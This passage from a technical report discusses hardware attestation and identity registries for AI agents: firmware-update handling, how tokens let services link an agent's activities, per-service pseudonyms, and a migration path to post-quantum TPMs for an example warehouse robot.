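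Firmware updates are another difficulty because the cloud company updates its servers without asking the planner's owner. Novak and Birkholz say that an update should not make attestation fail if it doesn't materially affect security. The key store's rule refers to the verifier's result instead of raw hashes, so the verifier can give the same result for the old and new firmware. Novak and Birkholz don't say how the verifier should decide which changes are harmless. If it accepts every version the manufacturer has signed, it will also accept a rollback to an older one.

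The method suits the planner but not R7. It excludes long-running programs that need individual keys, and R7 needs one because the warehouse has to know which robot took the goods.

### Linking an agent's activities

A permanent name lets services combine their records. Suppose a developer's personal agent looks up a medical condition on one website and applies for jobs on another. If both sites receive the same name and share their data, they can link the two activities and perhaps identify the developer. For R7, the risk is mostly commercial. Two suppliers could compare records and learn that the same warehouse buys from both.

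In the May version, Drake argued that the reasons for protecting people's anonymity, such as dignity and free expression, don't apply to machines, and that lasting names make agents accountable. This argument is reasonable for a delivery robot on a public street but weaker for a personal agent, whose activity closely follows its owner's. In the October version, Drake acknowledged that an agent's name can indirectly expose information about its operator, customer or user.

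The registry limits some of this exposure. It encrypts the stored fingerprints, keeps them out of public answers, and lets agents reduce their public entry to a minimum. But the registrar can still tell which services an agent uses, because each token it issues names the intended service. Drake says otherwise in the May version. An agent that uses one service for eight hours needs 96 five-minute tokens, and the registrar could use them to reconstruct the agent's working day. The May version required registrars to delete their logs of issued tokens within 24 hours, while the October version leaves the time limit to the policies of the operator and the registry's governing body.

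Several methods could make it harder for services to link an agent's activities.

| Method | What a service sees | Who can still link the activities | What the service loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate attestation key for each service | A key that no other service sees | Whoever certified the keys | A shared history across services |
| A pseudonym for each service | A stable name used only there | Whoever assigned the names | A shared history across services |
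| Selective disclosure | One fact, such as "this agent has a TPM" | Possibly the issuer of the proof | The ability to recognise a returning agent |

A TPM can create many attestation keys, and R7 needs to show its endorsement key only to the party that certifies them. R7 must use a different key and a different pseudonym with each service, because two services could otherwise link R7's activity by comparing either one.

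In Drake's design, each TPM has one registered signing key, and every token contains the agent's permanent name and, in its usual form, the matching public key. The design doesn't provide separate keys or pseudonyms. An agent may have a readable nickname, but it leads to the same record. Drake allows other applications to prove a fact such as the trust tier without showing the name, but this protects privacy only if the proof also omits the usual public key.

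Firmware evidence can also identify a machine. PCR 1 and its event log may include serial numbers, so a service that receives the full log could recognise R7 without its name. To avoid this, the verifier can withhold the log and send the service only the pass or fail result.

Services have good reasons to resist strong anonymity, because a service that sees only "this agent has a TPM" cannot block a particular abuser or limit each machine to one account. A stable pseudonym for each service is a better compromise for most agents, since each service can still recognise and block an agent, but two services cannot easily combine their records. A warehouse operator has little need for pseudonyms internally, because it already knows its own robots.

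### Factory keys and quantum computers

The October registry accepts only TPMs with a certified 2,048-bit RSA endorsement key. RSA relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. Factoring 3,233 into 53 × 61 is easy, but R7's number has about 617 digits. A large enough quantum computer could factor it with Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, which could also break elliptic-curve keys, the other common type.

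An attacker with such a computer wouldn't need to touch R7. The robot's tokens contain its public attestation key, so any service that had received a token could use the computer to derive the private key and sign false quotes. If the manufacturer's certificates also used RSA or elliptic curves, the attacker could forge certificates for TPMs that don't exist and create any number of hardware-backed identities. The firmware hashes are much less exposed, since the best known general quantum attack would need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find an input with a given SHA-256 value.

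Manufacturers are preparing TPMs that use post-quantum cryptography (PQC), which is designed to resist quantum computers. In August 2026 the Trusted Computing Group defined two labels for them, according to Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026). A "PQC-ready" TPM implements version 1.07 of the group's TPM profile for PCs, which sets the minimum post-quantum features. A "PQC-upgradable" TPM doesn't implement that version yet, but an upgrade can add the features.

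The labels are meant to help buyers spot products that support a new algorithm but lack other necessary parts, such as quantum-safe identities and attestation. The group plans to certify PQC-ready TPMs but had not yet set the requirements. Help Net Security notes that identity keys may have to stay secure for decades. A warehouse buying robots to last ten years should therefore ask for evidence of version 1.07 support, or at least a firm commitment to an upgrade.

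After a TPM gains new algorithms, the manufacturer still has to certify a new endorsement key, and the registry has to accept it. Drake does not claim post-quantum security and would have to revise the specification to allow another type of TPM key. The revised specification would need to recognise that the old and new keys belong to the same chip, or an upgraded TPM could support two identities.

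Once the registry accepts the new keys, R7 can enrol a post-quantum device under its existing name and retire the old device. R7 has to do this while its RSA key is still secure, because the registry won't accept a key known to be compromised as proof that R7 is the same agent. If the operator waits until attackers can break RSA, the strict recovery rule will apply to the whole fleet at once, and every robot without a post-quantum backup will lose its name.
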